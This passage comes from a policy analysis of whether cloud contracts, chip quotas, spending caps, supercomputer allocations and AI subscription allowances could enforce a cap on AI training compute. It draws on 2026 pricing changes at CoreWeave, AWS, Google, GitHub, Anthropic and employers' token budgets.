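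How tightly the ceiling binds depends on whether more chips are for sale, and in 2026 they were scarce, at least at CoreWeave. In August, CEO Michael Intrator said that near-term capacity "remains effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). In November, he told analysts that the company could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers but was choosing to hold some back (Gulf News, 2026, *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast*). CoreWeave was therefore rationing chips, since it withheld some from customers who were willing to pay for them.

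In July, CoreWeave put up its prices by 25% across its range, and it added a further 10% before the quarter ended, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). The two increases compound to 37.5%. Rents for older Nvidia chips, including the H100's generation, rose by 30% to 50% in a single quarter. At that rate, the $2.50 hour in the example would now cost between $3.25 and $3.75.

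A developer with a fixed-price reservation pays none of that increase until its contract ends. New customers, customers renewing their contracts and customers buying extra hours pay the higher price. A general price increase therefore does very little to restrain the developers that already hold the most compute, which are the ones a cap on large training runs would target.

All of this evidence comes from one company, which benefits when investors believe demand is strong. But the price increases would be hard to explain if customers could easily find the same chips elsewhere.

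Even so, scarcity is a poor substitute for a cap. It limits a developer to what suppliers have built, which is unrelated to the level a regulator considers dangerous. It also favours customers who can sign for five years and pay a fifth of the price in advance, so it constrains a university more than it constrains OpenAI. Scarcity also may not last. CoreWeave doubled the electrical power serving its chips in the first nine months of 2026, to more than 1.7 gigawatts.

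### How developers get more

A customer can most easily exceed its reserved capacity by signing another order form with the same supplier. About 85% of the growth in CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 came from existing customers. A customer with an option to expand is in a stronger position because the supplier has already agreed to sell, which puts the customer ahead of other buyers when chips are scarce.

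Some cloud companies also rent out spare chips at short notice in spot markets, where the price moves with demand and the supplier can usually take the chips back. Spot markets suit small experiments and jobs that can stop and restart. They are much less useful for large training runs, which need thousands of linked chips for weeks, and they offer few chips when a supplier's capacity is already sold.

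A bigger gap in enforcement arises when a developer rents from several clouds at once, because each supplier can limit only its own chips and may not know what the others have sold. OpenAI, for example, buys from both Microsoft and CoreWeave. Until October 2025, Microsoft had a right of first refusal on OpenAI's compute, so OpenAI had to offer it the chance to supply new capacity before going elsewhere. That right would have put Microsoft in a good position to track OpenAI's total compute, but Microsoft gave it up in the same deal that brought the $250 billion commitment.

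Anthropic has spread its purchases even more widely. It uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, according to the law firm BCLP's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026). The CoreWeave deal added another supplier. BCLP also explains that switching is slow because engineers tune a model and its training software to one kind of chip, and moving the work to another takes a lot of effort and may reduce performance. A developer that reaches its limit halfway through a run on Trainium therefore can't quickly move the run to TPUs.

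A developer may not need to rent more chips from its supplier to expand a training run. It can move the work of serving finished models to a second cloud and use the freed chips for training. BCLP says serving is easier to move than training, though not easy. The first supplier could not then detect the larger training run from the number of chips rented.

Cloud companies also rent from one another. Microsoft accounted for about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, while competing with it for customers. A cloud company that runs short of chips can rent more from another, so a limit on the hardware it owns wouldn't necessarily limit how much computing power it can offer a developer.

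The last route is for a developer to build its own data centres, which takes longest but leaves no cloud supplier to enforce limits. CoreWeave warns investors that its customers may do this. For investors, the risk is lost revenue, but a regulator that relied on cloud contracts would also lose its means of enforcement.

### Which terms would have to change

The parties would have to set a maximum to turn such a contract into a compute cap. The limit on capacity should be measured in TPP rather than number of chips, so that replacing old chips with faster ones counts towards it. A cap on total work also needs a limit on the number of operations. The maximum should cover the customer's subsidiaries, because companies under the same control as OpenAI or Meta can place orders under the existing agreements. The contract would also have to prevent on-demand use and options to expand from taking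 the customer past the maximum.

The maximum belongs in the order form. Under CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI, the order form prevails if it conflicts with the master agreement, and a material violation of an order form is a material breach, which can lead to termination. But a training run could finish before service ends, because termination comes after a period for fixing the breach, and CoreWeave must then keep providing the service for a transition period. The parties would therefore also have to add overuse to the short list of reasons for suspending service.

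Under their contract, OpenAI normally stops paying while CoreWeave suspends its service, but it must keep paying if a regulator or a law-enforcement order requires the suspension and OpenAI's own breach is the sole cause. The parties could extend this exception to suspensions for overuse, so that CoreWeave wouldn't lose money by enforcing the cap.

The simplest way to keep a take-or-pay customer from paying for hours it can't use is to reserve no more than the cap allows. If a government later lowers the cap, the supplier could buy back the hours above it. In a market like that of late 2026, this needn't cost much, because CoreWeave could refund $2.50 for an hour and rent it to a waiting customer for $3.25 or more. In a weak market, it would lose money on every hour it bought back. Its lenders would probably object too, since CoreWeave owes about $47 billion and has used its customers' promised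 payments as security for loans.

Nvidia already protects CoreWeave from part of that risk. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) reports that the deal requires Nvidia to buy CoreWeave's unused capacity through 2032. A guarantee like this makes it cheaper for a supplier to turn a customer away. Because the chips go to another user, it helps enforce a cap on one developer but not a limit on total compute use worldwide.

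To account for compute bought from other clouds, the contract would have to require the customer to report its total compute, including any chips it owns. OpenAI has accepted a comparable duty about its finances, which requires it to warn CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay its fees within the next four months. Reporting compute would be more sensitive because it would show a supplier how much business its competitors were getting, so an independent auditor might have to collect the figures.

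Even with all these changes, two companies that agree on a cap can also agree to raise it in a new order form that nobody else would see. A cap meant to protect other people therefore needs either an outsider who must consent to any change or a law that forbids sales above the cap.

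## Quotas, spending limits and research allocations

Few cloud customers negotiate a contract like OpenAI's. Most open an account, share the provider's machines with thousands of other customers and pay for what they use. The provider's software approves or rejects each request for a chip or a model, so it can refuse a customer in under a second, with no need for a lawyer or a new order form. Whether it does so depends on what it checks and how current its data is.

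### Quotas and timed reservations

A chip quota limits how many chips an account can run at once in one region. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure all set quotas for AI chips, and new accounts often start at or near zero. If a customer with a quota of 16 chips asks for a 17th, the request fails. The customer can ask for a higher quota, and the provider decides whether to grant it. To enforce the quota, the software only has to count the chips running at that moment, so it needs no billing data.

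Quotas also apply to the use of AI models. Amazon Bedrock is the AWS service that sells access to models from Anthropic and other companies. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands support for Service Quotas* describes separate limits on the tokens a customer may send and receive each minute. A customer over the limit must wait and try again, so the quota slows use but doesn't stop it. At one million tokens a minute, an account can still process about 43 billion tokens in a 30-day month.

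Providers use quotas to share out scarce machines and to limit how much a new customer can owe before paying its first bill. Neither purpose requires a fixed total, and a customer with a good payment record can usually get a higher quota.

A timed reservation limits the total computation a customer can run on it. AWS sells Capacity Blocks, which let a customer prepay for a cluster of AI chips for fixed dates. According to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, a block can last from 1 to 182 days and contain up to 64 instances (rented servers), and a customer can have up to 256 instances across several blocks. At eight chips per server, 256 instances would contain 2,048 chips. If these were H100s running a single job at 40% utilisation for all 182 days, they would complete about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU's threshold.

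A block ends at a set time, even if the job isn't finished. AWS begins terminating the servers at 11:00 UTC on the last day and closes the block at 11:30. It sends a warning beforehand so that the customer can save its work. Since November 2024, customers have been able to extend a block if a job takes longer than expected (AWS, *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks now supports instant start times and extensions*, 2024), but only if the chips are still free, so a developer can't count on an extension.

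Customers that want a model rather than chips can reserve throughput, meaning the capacity to process a set number of tokens a minute. The customer also controls what happens to requests above that amount. In 2025, Google Cloud passed them to its ordinary metered service unless the customer opted out, while Azure rejected them unless the customer had set up this "spillover" in advance. The reservation is a hard cap if spillover is off and a soft cap with an overage charge if it is on.

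### Budgets and late billing data

A budget in a cloud account usually sends alerts but doesn't stop spending. With AWS Budgets, the customer chooses a sum and gets an email when spending approaches or passes it. AWS updates the figures up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and some use takes longer to show up as a charge. A customer renting 1,000 H100s at $3 an hour each can spend $36,000 in a 12-hour gap between updates. In 2025, Azure's budgets also sent alerts and left everything running, and the cost data usually arrived 8 to 24 hours late.

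AWS's *Configuring budget actions* describes how customers can attach actions to a budget that block new resources or stop particular servers, either automatically or after someone approves. But many customers use Auto Scaling to keep a set number of servers running, and AWS warns that Auto Scaling will restart servers that a budget action has stopped, or launch new ones in their place.

The delay in enforcing a spending limit is partly the customer's choice. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock*, a guide on the company's community site, explains how customers can build a limit on each user's spending, which Bedrock lacked in mid-2026. One version uses the exact bill, runs about an hour late and costs about $3.50 a month to operate. The other adds up costs from a log of requests, works almost immediately and costs about $15.50 a month.

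But fast estimates can be badly wrong. iTnews' *Shocked AWS customers receive astronomical bill estimates* (2026) reported that in July 2026, AWS customers who normally spent tens of dollars a month received alerts about bills in the billions. The estimation system had a wrong unit price, and AWS stopped producing estimates while its engineers looked for a fix. A hard cap that relied on those figures would have shut down customers who had spent almost nothing.

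### Bills that ran far past the budget

Budgets gave several customers little protection in 2026. In February, someone obtained a Google Cloud API key, a string of characters that identifies the account to bill, belonging to a small development company in Mexico. The thief used it to run Google's Gemini models, and the company, which normally spent about $180 a month, was billed $82,314.44 in about two days. By 5 March, Google had not reduced the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that one of the developers complained to other users that Google had no basic safeguard against such a spike, and suggested freezing an account until someone could review it.

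The thief was spending about $1,700 an hour. If Google had enforced a $1,000 cap using spending figures that were ten minutes old, the bill would have stopped at about $1,300, but with figures 12 hours old it would have passed $21,000.

Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, had a budget of A$10 on his Google Cloud account and woke up to a bill of A$25,672.86, or about US$18,400. The Tom's Hardware article *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* explains that an attacker found a forgotten key in a project he had published and used it to make more than 60,000 requests overnight.

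Google's own limit on Davies's account also failed. Google sorts Gemini customers into tiers, each with a maximum bill, and the limit for his tier was $2,000. When spending passed $1,000, Google's system automatically moved the account to a higher tier with a limit between $20,000 and $100,000, according to Tech & Business. Davies needed several days to reach a human in customer support, and Google then waived the charge. He also found nine safety features that could have prevented the attack but were turned off.

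Automatic promotion makes sense if the limit exists to protect Google from customers who can't pay, since a customer that spends more is usually a growing business. But it raises the limit in response to the spending that the limit was supposed to stop, and a developer trying to exceed a compute cap would also look like a growing business.

AWS had a similar problem. Speed (2026) reported in *Bedrock and a hard place* that a reader of The Register, a technology news site, ran up a bill of $30,141.33 in April 2026 while trying Anthropic's Claude Opus on Bedrock. The reader had turned on Cost Anomaly Detection, the AWS tool that warns of unusual spending, but it did not yet cover models that other companies supply through Bedrock, such as Claude. AWS (2026) extended the tool to those models on 19 August.

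### Spending caps that stop service

Google introduced monthly spending caps for Gemini on 16 March 2026 (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). Seven months earlier, a billing fault had left some developers facing charges of more than $70,000 for services they had never used (PPC Land, 2026). On 29 July, Google added caps to its main billing system (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud adds AI spend caps & early anomaly alerts*).

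Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a spending cap that relies on costs estimated from list prices, which is faster than waiting for the final bill. The system sends alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget. Once estimated costs exceed the budget, it blocks new requests until the start of the next month but lets requests already in progress finish. The block isn't instant, and the customer pays for any usage before it takes effect. In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026), a post on Google's forum, a user with a €600 limit reported charges of €1,006.55 at the end of May.

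Google's cap would have three weaknesses as a limit on compute. It leaves rented servers running, so it wouldn't stop a training run that had already started. Each cap covers one service in one project, so a customer can continue in another project. And anyone with the right permission on the account can lift the cap, after which it won't trigger again that month unless someone raises the amount.

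AWS went further in August 2026 with a spending limit that pauses a whole project, including its servers. Help Net Security's *AWS’s new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026) reports that AWS is introducing it gradually, for new customers only. The lowest limit is $20 a month, or more if the project already has a lot running. Customers can also choose gentler steps that begin earlier. AWS then blocks new resources about a week before the project would reach its limit, pauses idle ones two days later, and starts pausing the most expensive ones a day after that.

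These stops can do serious damage. If the most expensive item is reserved throughput for a model the customer has fine-tuned, AWS deletes both the reservation and the model's weights, and the customer has to train the model again. A project that stays paused for 90 days loses all its data. AWS recommends the limits mainly for experiments and warns customers in its terms not to use them for critical systems or government data. A hard cap on an ordinary business account could shut down a hospital's software because of an unexpectedly busy week, which helps explain why cloud companies preferred alerts for so long.

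AWS and Google also seem to differ on who pays for use beyond a spending limit when the software is slow to stop it. The AWS instructions mention use that AWS did not charge for, which suggests that it absorbs the overshoot, at least until the owner raises the limit. Its terms let it withdraw spending limits from customers who repeatedly exceed them, according to ConductAtlas's copy (2026). Google bills for the overshoot, so if AWS does absorb it, AWS has a financial reason to stop customers quickly that Google lacks.

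Checking the budget before work starts can reduce the overshoot. In December 2026, AWS announced Bedrock Gateway, which gives each user, group or application a dollar budget. AWS chief executive Matt Garman said the budget is "enforced before a request ever gets to the model" (Goldstuck, *AWS re:Invent*). Only selected customers can use it so far, according to CIOL's *AWS Targets Faster Application Launches and Lower AI Costs for Scaling Businesses* (2026). Plenty of customers want such limits. ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026) reports that Uber spent its whole AI budget for the year in four months and then capped what its staff could spend.

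Customers can exceed their budgets even when a provider checks their spending before each request. Cloudflare sells a gateway that does this check before passing a request to a model, but it records the cost only after the model has finished. A burst of simultaneous requests can therefore exceed the limit, according to Cloudflare's *Spend limits*. Suppose a customer has spent $99 of a $100 budget and 500 requests arrive at once, each costing 50 cents. All of them pass the check, and the customer ends up spending $349. A provider could prevent this by deducting the highest possible cost of each request before it starts and refunding the difference afterwards.

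| Control | What happens at the limit | Who can raise the limit | Age of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip quota | Refuses more chips | The provider, on request | Current |
| AWS Capacity Block | Shuts down the servers | The customer, if chips are free | Current |
| Reserved throughput | Refuses requests, or charges the metered price | The customer | Current |
| AWS Budgets | Sends an alert, with optional blocks | The customer | 8–12 hours or more |
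| Google spending cap | Refuses new requests | The customer | Faster than billing, but not instant |
| AWS spending limit | Pauses the project | The project's owner | Not published |

The customer can raise the limit in every row except the first. That is reasonable for tools that protect customers from thieves and their own mistakes. It also works inside a company, where the finance department can control the limit and stop engineers from raising it. But a developer that wants to exceed a compute cap would change the setting. For a cap to protect outsiders, the provider would have to stop the customer from raising it, and an outsider would have to approve any increase, as with a negotiated contract.

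Providers can also withdraw spending caps. OpenAI removed its hard caps for developers earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July, according to Torii, which sells subscription management software. Some customers dislike hard limits. When Google announced maximum bills for its tiers, a customer named Donald asked on Google's developer forum why it couldn't just charge for the extra use.

### How research centres grant and charge hours

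Publicly funded research computing centres ration computer time without selling it. Scientists apply for a grant of hours, reviewers choose among the applications, and the centre deducts the hours each job uses. EuroHPC JU, the EU body that funds a network of supercomputers, offers time on them for free but expects a report at the end. Start-ups and small companies can use a quicker route to get up to 50,000 GPU-hours for at most three months, with a decision in four working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. A cloud company charging $3 per GPU-hour would bill $150,000 for 50,000 hours.

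The largest grants are much bigger. One US Department of Energy programme has 20 million node-hours to allocate on Frontier, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Each node is a server with four AI chips. DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* limits each project's request to 2 million node-hours, and reviewers won't read a proposal that asks for more. At 40% utilisation, 2 million node-hours come to about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU's threshold. Oak Ridge's own small grants are typically 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours, according to OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?*.

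NERSC, the Department of Energy's computing centre in Berkeley, California, publishes its whole tariff in NERSC's *QOSes and Charges*. The charge for a job is

charge = hours × nodes × priority factor × machine factor

The machine factor is 1 on Perlmutter, NERSC's current supercomputer, so a five-hour job on 100 nodes is charged 500 node-hours at normal priority. Scientists can move a job up the queue at double the normal rate. Once a project has used 20% of its grant on such jobs, the rate rises to four times normal, and the same job is charged 2,000 node-hours. Jobs on GPU nodes that can tolerate interruptions are charged a quarter of the normal rate after the first two hours.

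Scientists decide for themselves whether running a job sooner is worth the surcharge. The surcharge is deducted from a fixed grant of computing time, so every urgent job leaves less time for later. Laboratories can't buy more time, so a rich one can't outbid a poor one. A cloud customer, by contrast, could pay the same surcharge from next month's revenue.

NERSC charges for every node a job has reserved, even if the job runs on only one, because nobody else could use the others. Discoverer, a supercomputer in Bulgaria, applies the same idea within a single server. Its *SLURM GPU billing* explains that a job might request one GPU but take all of the server's processors and memory, which leaves the other seven GPUs useless to everyone else. The system charges such a job about eight times the normal rate. A project that uses up its budget this way loses its remaining GPU-hours for the period.

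Funders also take back time that projects are slow to use. Under the Department of Energy Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, a project that had used less than 10% of its hours by 1 November 2026 faced losing a quarter of its unused hours. A project that had used 5% of 1 million hours would have stood to lose 237,500. LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, cuts a project to 60% of its grant after six months unless it has used more than 40% by then, according to LUMI's *Resource cut-off policy* (2026). These rules move time to people who are ready to use it, but like take-or-pay contracts, they also give every project a reason to run unnecessary work.

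### What happens when the hours run out

At most of these centres, a project that has used up its grant can keep running jobs. NERSC finalises each day's accounts early the next morning. If a project's balance has run out, its members can submit jobs only to the "overrun" queue, unless they belong to another project with time left. Overrun jobs are free, but they have the lowest priority, and after two hours NERSC can interrupt them for more important work.

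Oak Ridge doesn't disable projects that exceed their grants either. It lowers their priority or limits their jobs, so that projects with hours remaining go first but the machine stays busy, as Renaud explained in *OLCF Best Practices & New User Overview* (2025). Under Oak Ridge's 2008 *Scheduling Policy*, the scheduler treated a job from a project at 100% to 125% of its grant as if it had joined the queue 30 days later than it did, and let it run for at most 12 hours. Above 125%, the delay was 365 days and the longest run was four hours. Argonne National Laboratory also lets projects that have used up their grants continue, often at low priority, according to its computing facility, ALCF.

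The centres allow this because an idle supercomputer costs nearly as much as a busy one. The Swedish centre NSC gives this reason in *The hard limit for how much computing time a project may use*, then explains why it had to add a hard limit anyway. NSC's jobs can last up to seven days, so a project that had used up its time could start many long jobs on a quiet Sunday evening and occupy the machine through the working week while higher-priority projects waited. Low priority affects only when a job starts, so it didn't protect the other projects once those jobs were running. NERSC deals with the same problem without a hard limit by keeping the right to interrupt overrun jobs.

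An overrun queue protects other users but does very little to limit total compute. When demand is low, a project can run far past its grant and pay nothing. That is harmless if the limit exists because machines are scarce, but an overrun queue would be useless for enforcing a limit on dangerous training runs, which are just as dangerous when demand is low.

The research centres have most of what they would need to enforce a stricter cap. Every job goes through a scheduler, and the user must state in advance how many nodes it needs and for how long, so the scheduler can calculate the largest possible charge before the job starts. NERSC and Oak Ridge both use Slurm, a scheduler with an optional setting that holds a job back unless the remaining balance covers its full requested time. This setting avoids both the late bills of the cloud companies and the burst of requests that gets past Cloudflare's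 check. Without it, a job that starts when the balance is small can leave the account far below zero. The Ohio Supercomputer Center accepted that risk in its *Negative Balance Policy Proposal*, which would block new jobs once the daily accounts showed a negative balance but let queued and running jobs continue to add charges.

A project's members also can't raise its total themselves. At NERSC, the lead scientist can redistribute the project's hours among its members, but has to request additional hours from the people who award them. Those people have other applicants waiting and receive no money for approving the request.

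A cloud provider could run the same check on rented chips and refuse any job that would take a customer past its cap. The software is free and widely used. But unlike NERSC, a cloud company would lose income when it turned a job away.

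## Allowances and overage charges for using AI models

Most people who use AI buy a model's output, by subscription or by the token, instead of renting chips. The seller runs the model on hardware that it owns or rents. Like a cloud company, it can stop customers when they reach a limit or charge them for the excess. Several sellers of coding tools moved towards charging for excess use in 2025 and 2026, and the results are some of the best evidence on whether charging reduces use.

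### How sellers meter and limit use

Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, meters usage in a fairly typical way. It counts input tokens (what the user sends), output tokens (what the model writes) and cached tokens (text the model stores or reuses), according to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for organizations and enterprises*. Each token has a price that depends on the model, and GitHub converts the total into credits worth one cent each. Jacobs's *GitHub just switched Copilot to metered billing* puts the price of a million output tokens at about $1.25 for GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, and about $30 for the much larger GPT-5.5.

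Long conversations are also expensive, because the software usually sends the whole history back to the model with each new message. If every exchange adds 2,000 tokens, a chat of 50 messages sends 2.55 million input tokens in total. Splitting the same 50 messages evenly into ten chats reduces the total to 300,000. Sellers usually charge less for cached text, which reduces the difference in cost. An agent, a program that works through a task in many steps, builds up a history in the same way, and one request from a user can lead to hundreds of calls to the model.

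Subscriptions usually come with an allowance that refills after a few hours, a week or a month. Some allowances refill all at once, while rolling allowances refill gradually as old use drops out of the count. A five-hour limit protects the seller's machines from surges in demand but does little to limit the weekly total of an agent that runs day and night. A week contains 33 five-hour periods, and the agent uses the allowance in all of them, while a person at a desk might use it in ten. A weekly limit equal to 15 full periods would stop the agent without affecting the person.

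A subscriber who reaches the limit may have to wait, move to a more expensive plan or buy credits. OpenAI is introducing a single allowance for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in December 2026 that offers all three options, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT paid plans get combined Codex usage limit from December*.

Sellers added these limits because subscribers on a flat price pay nothing for extra use, while the seller still pays for the computing. This was tolerable when people typed their own questions, which limited how much they could use. Agents can work all night, so a few subscribers can run up costs far above what they pay.

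### Three coding tools that changed their terms

Cursor, a code editor that sells access to other companies' models, changed its terms on 16 June 2025. Its $20-a-month Pro plan had included 500 requests, with each request to Anthropic's Sonnet models counting as two. Cursor's *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes* describes the new plan, which included at least $20 of model use at API prices (the per-token rates that developers pay) and unlimited use if Cursor picked the model. Customers could buy more at cost or take a new $200 plan. In *Cursor*, Willison quotes the company's explanation that the hardest requests cost it about ten times as much as simple ones.

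Cursor estimated that $20 would buy about 225 requests to Sonnet 4 or 650 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The old plan allowed 250 requests, so the average Sonnet user lost only a little and GPT-4.1 users gained. People with hard requests lost the most, because the new allowance covered only 22 requests if each cost 90 cents, ten times the Sonnet average.

Many customers didn't understand the change, and some received bills they hadn't expected. Cursor's chief executive admitted in *Clarifying our pricing* on 4 July that the company had "missed the mark" (Truell, 2025). Cursor offered full refunds for unexpected charges since 16 June but kept the new system. In 2026, large employers were setting budgets for Cursor in dollars' worth of tokens.

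Before Anthropic introduced weekly limits on Claude in August 2025, its coding agent, Claude Code, had at least seven partial or major outages in a month (TechBriefly, 2025). On 28 July, Anthropic emailed subscribers that some people were sharing accounts, reselling access or running Claude around the clock, which left less capacity for everyone else (*Anthropic introduces new weekly limits for paid subs*, posted by tankenmate, 2025). Subscribers already had an allowance that reset every five hours. From 28 August, Anthropic added a weekly limit for all models and another for Opus 4 (*Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August*, The Decoder, 2025).

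Subscribers to the Pro plan could expect 40 to 80 hours a week with Sonnet 4 in Claude Code. One session running nonstop would use that up in two or three days, and four at once would take 10 to 20 hours. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, based on usage at the time, but running several agents at once has since become much more common. VentureBeat reported that some developers complained Anthropic was punishing many people for what a few had done.

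People on the more expensive Max plan could buy extra use at API prices, so for them the weekly limit was a soft cap. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving subscribers who paid $100, $200 or $500 a month an equal amount in API credits, which expire if unused. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI introduced a similar benefit the same month. Limits set because machines are scarce can loosen when the seller gets more machines or a rival makes a better offer.

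GitHub made the most complete switch, announcing in April 2026 that it would replace the monthly allowance of "premium requests" it had introduced in 2025 with billing by tokens from 1 June. GitHub (2026) explained that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same, and that it had been absorbing much of the difference. Subscription prices stayed at $10 a month for Pro, $39 for Pro+, $19 per user for Business and $39 per user for Enterprise. GitHub first promised credits equal to the price of each plan, but by the launch Pro included $15 of credits and Pro+ $70.

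Under the old system, subscribers who ran out of premium requests could switch to a cheaper model. GitHub ended that, so they had to stop or pay. It also wrote that billing by use would reduce "the need to gate heavy users", and promised to loosen other limits once the new billing began. GitHub wanted heavy users to pay for their use, but didn't particularly want them to use less.

Companies can block their staff from further use when the included credits run out. But a spending limit stops usage only if an administrator also switches on that option. GitHub warns that otherwise the limit just triggers a notification and the charges continue, as happened with cloud budgets that emailed customers without stopping usage. GitHub's *AI credit pools for cost centers in the billing UI* (2026) describes a similar choice for single departments, which administrators can limit to the credits that come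 with their own licences.

GitHub has also taken steps to secure payment. In April it paused self-service purchases of its Business plan to protect the service. In September it began readmitting business customers who pay by card or PayPal, but it required payment for each user before access and warned that customers might have to pay again to continue beyond their allowance (GitHub, 2026). *GitHub to developers* (Bhatia) reports that on 28 October GitHub began letting Enterprise customers use Copilot without a separate subscription and pay only for the credits they use. These customers have no allowance, so their use is limited only by the limits they set themselves.

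### What happened to use when the meter started

Many individual developers were furious in June. One Pro+ subscriber used 8% of a month's credits in two hours, and another complained of paying more than $6 for a single request, according to a Register article reposted by SoylentNews (2026). Some became more careful. Jacobs quotes the developer Henri Kinnunen, who used 161 credits ($1.61) in a productive day by asking for small, deliberate changes.

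Others planned to leave. One subscriber intended to use up the Pro+ credits in a week and then switch for the rest of the month to OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. That person would use Copilot less but might not use any less compute.

Total use of Copilot's agents went up. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in October that credit consumption from GitHub's agentic features had more than doubled (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Agents drafted more than 40% of pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub in September, up from 17% in March, according to The Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding*.

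Neither figure isolates the effect of the price. Models improved over those months and more people tried agents, so use might have grown faster without metered pricing. Total use could also have grown while most people cut back. Suppose the price leads 90 casual users to halve their spending from $10 to $5 a month, while ten heavy users increase theirs from $100 to $250. Total spending would still rise from $1,900 to $2,950.

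Heavier use would suit the companies selling AI. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella said in April that the company's AI business was "more about getting intense users and intense usage" than about the number of subscribers, as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI success is "more about getting intense..."* (2026). OpenAI similarly presents usage-based pricing as a way for customers to spend more as they find more value.

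Sellers still offer hard caps. Since 2 November 2026, new licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot Business, the version for smaller companies, have come with usage billing switched on and a preset monthly limit when bought through Microsoft's resellers. When a customer reaches the limit, Microsoft suspends the affected services until the credits renew, according to ChannelNews' *Microsoft accélère le basculement de Copilot vers la facturation à l’usage* (2026). A small business has good reason to want protection from a very large bill, and its administrators can change the limit.

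### Employers' budgets for staff

Employees don't pay for the tokens they use when their company covers the bill, and for part of 2026, some also gained status by using more AI. Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and one of them built a dashboard ranking the 250 heaviest users. Some people left agents running for hours just to use more tokens, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month* (2026). The $221 million in the headline works out to about $3.70 per million tokens.

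Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on 19 May that many companies were already using up their token budgets for the year, Bloomberg's *Companies Push Employees to Use AI* reported. Uber capped staff spending at $1,500 a month per person for each coding tool. Tesla set a limit of $200 a week. Apple lowered the daily allowance for some engineering teams from $300 to $200 in October and was considering $100, according to Mint's *AI for everyone, but at what cost?*. The research firm SemiAnalysis spoke to more than 50 companies and found that most now had AI budgets, some as low as $250 per employee a month.

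The limits are easier to compare by the month. The table assumes 21 working days.

| Employer | Limit per person | Monthly equivalent | Beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | $29 a month from central funds | $29 | The project or team pays |
| Tesla | $200 a week | About $870 | Unknown |
| Uber | $1,500 a month for each coding tool | $1,500 per tool | Staff can ask for more |
| Workday and Stripe | About $2,000 a month | $2,000 | Unknown |
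| Apple, some engineering teams | $200 a day | $4,200 | Senior leaders can grant exemptions |

Work doesn't necessarily stop at these limits. Uber's annual budget failed as a cap because the company kept paying for the tools after the money ran out. Its new limit is stricter, but employees can seek permission to exceed it, according to *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget* (Lung, 2026). The limit also applies to each tool separately, so someone with two tools can spend $3,000 a month. Accenture said its $29 was not a hard limit, according to Business Today's *AI is changing how you work*. It is closer to an internal price, because a manager who wants more must pay for it from a project budget.

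Apple's old limit of $300 a day may have affected hardly anyone. Some employees told Bloomberg that few of their colleagues could use that much. eWeek's *Apple Reportedly Cuts Engineers’ AI Spending Cap by 33%* (2026) points out that lowering the limit to $200 saves Apple nothing on an engineer who was spending $150 a day. A limit of $100 would affect that engineer, who could then ask for an exemption.

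Employees also move work to tools that don't count against their token budgets. IBTimes UK reported that SemiAnalysis found some employees writing first drafts with Microsoft 365 Copilot, because it was exempt, and saving Claude or Codex for harder tasks. Microsoft cut its spending on Claude by more than a third and made OpenAI's models the default for its own programmers, but its staff may have used just as many tokens overall.

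Exemptions from a cap make sense when a company is protecting its own money, because they go to the people whose work seems most valuable, which is roughly what charging for use would achieve. But exemptions would seriously weaken a cap meant to restrain dangerous work, because a project that produces a much more capable model would have an excellent case for one.

### What the heaviest users spend

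OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at the list prices an outside customer would pay. That daily figure is more than Uber's monthly allowance for one tool, and it comes to about $50,000 a month over 21 working days. It was also 62% higher than in September. The researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, about twice as much as a month earlier.

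In a September report with the same title, OpenAI put the median at just over $600 a day in mid-August. The investor Tunguz read OpenAI's chart as showing $14 a day in late March, which would mean growth of about 170 times in roughly seven months.

OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and the researchers don't pay anything, so the $2,400 measures how much they use and doesn't by itself show that they would pay that much. But OpenAI could use the same chips to train models or serve customers. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. In a separate question about headcount, the median was 40%, or four colleagues in a team of ten. Respondents didn't have to give up what they offered, but these are very large sacrifices for people who usually want more compute and more colleagues.

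The price at which people cut back varies widely between users. The developer who complained about the $6 request may have been working on a hobby project that earns nothing. If the same request saved a company two hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, the company would keep buying such requests until the price reached $200, more than 30 times as much. A seller that charged everyone the same price would lose nearly all its other customers before the price was high enough to make the company stop.

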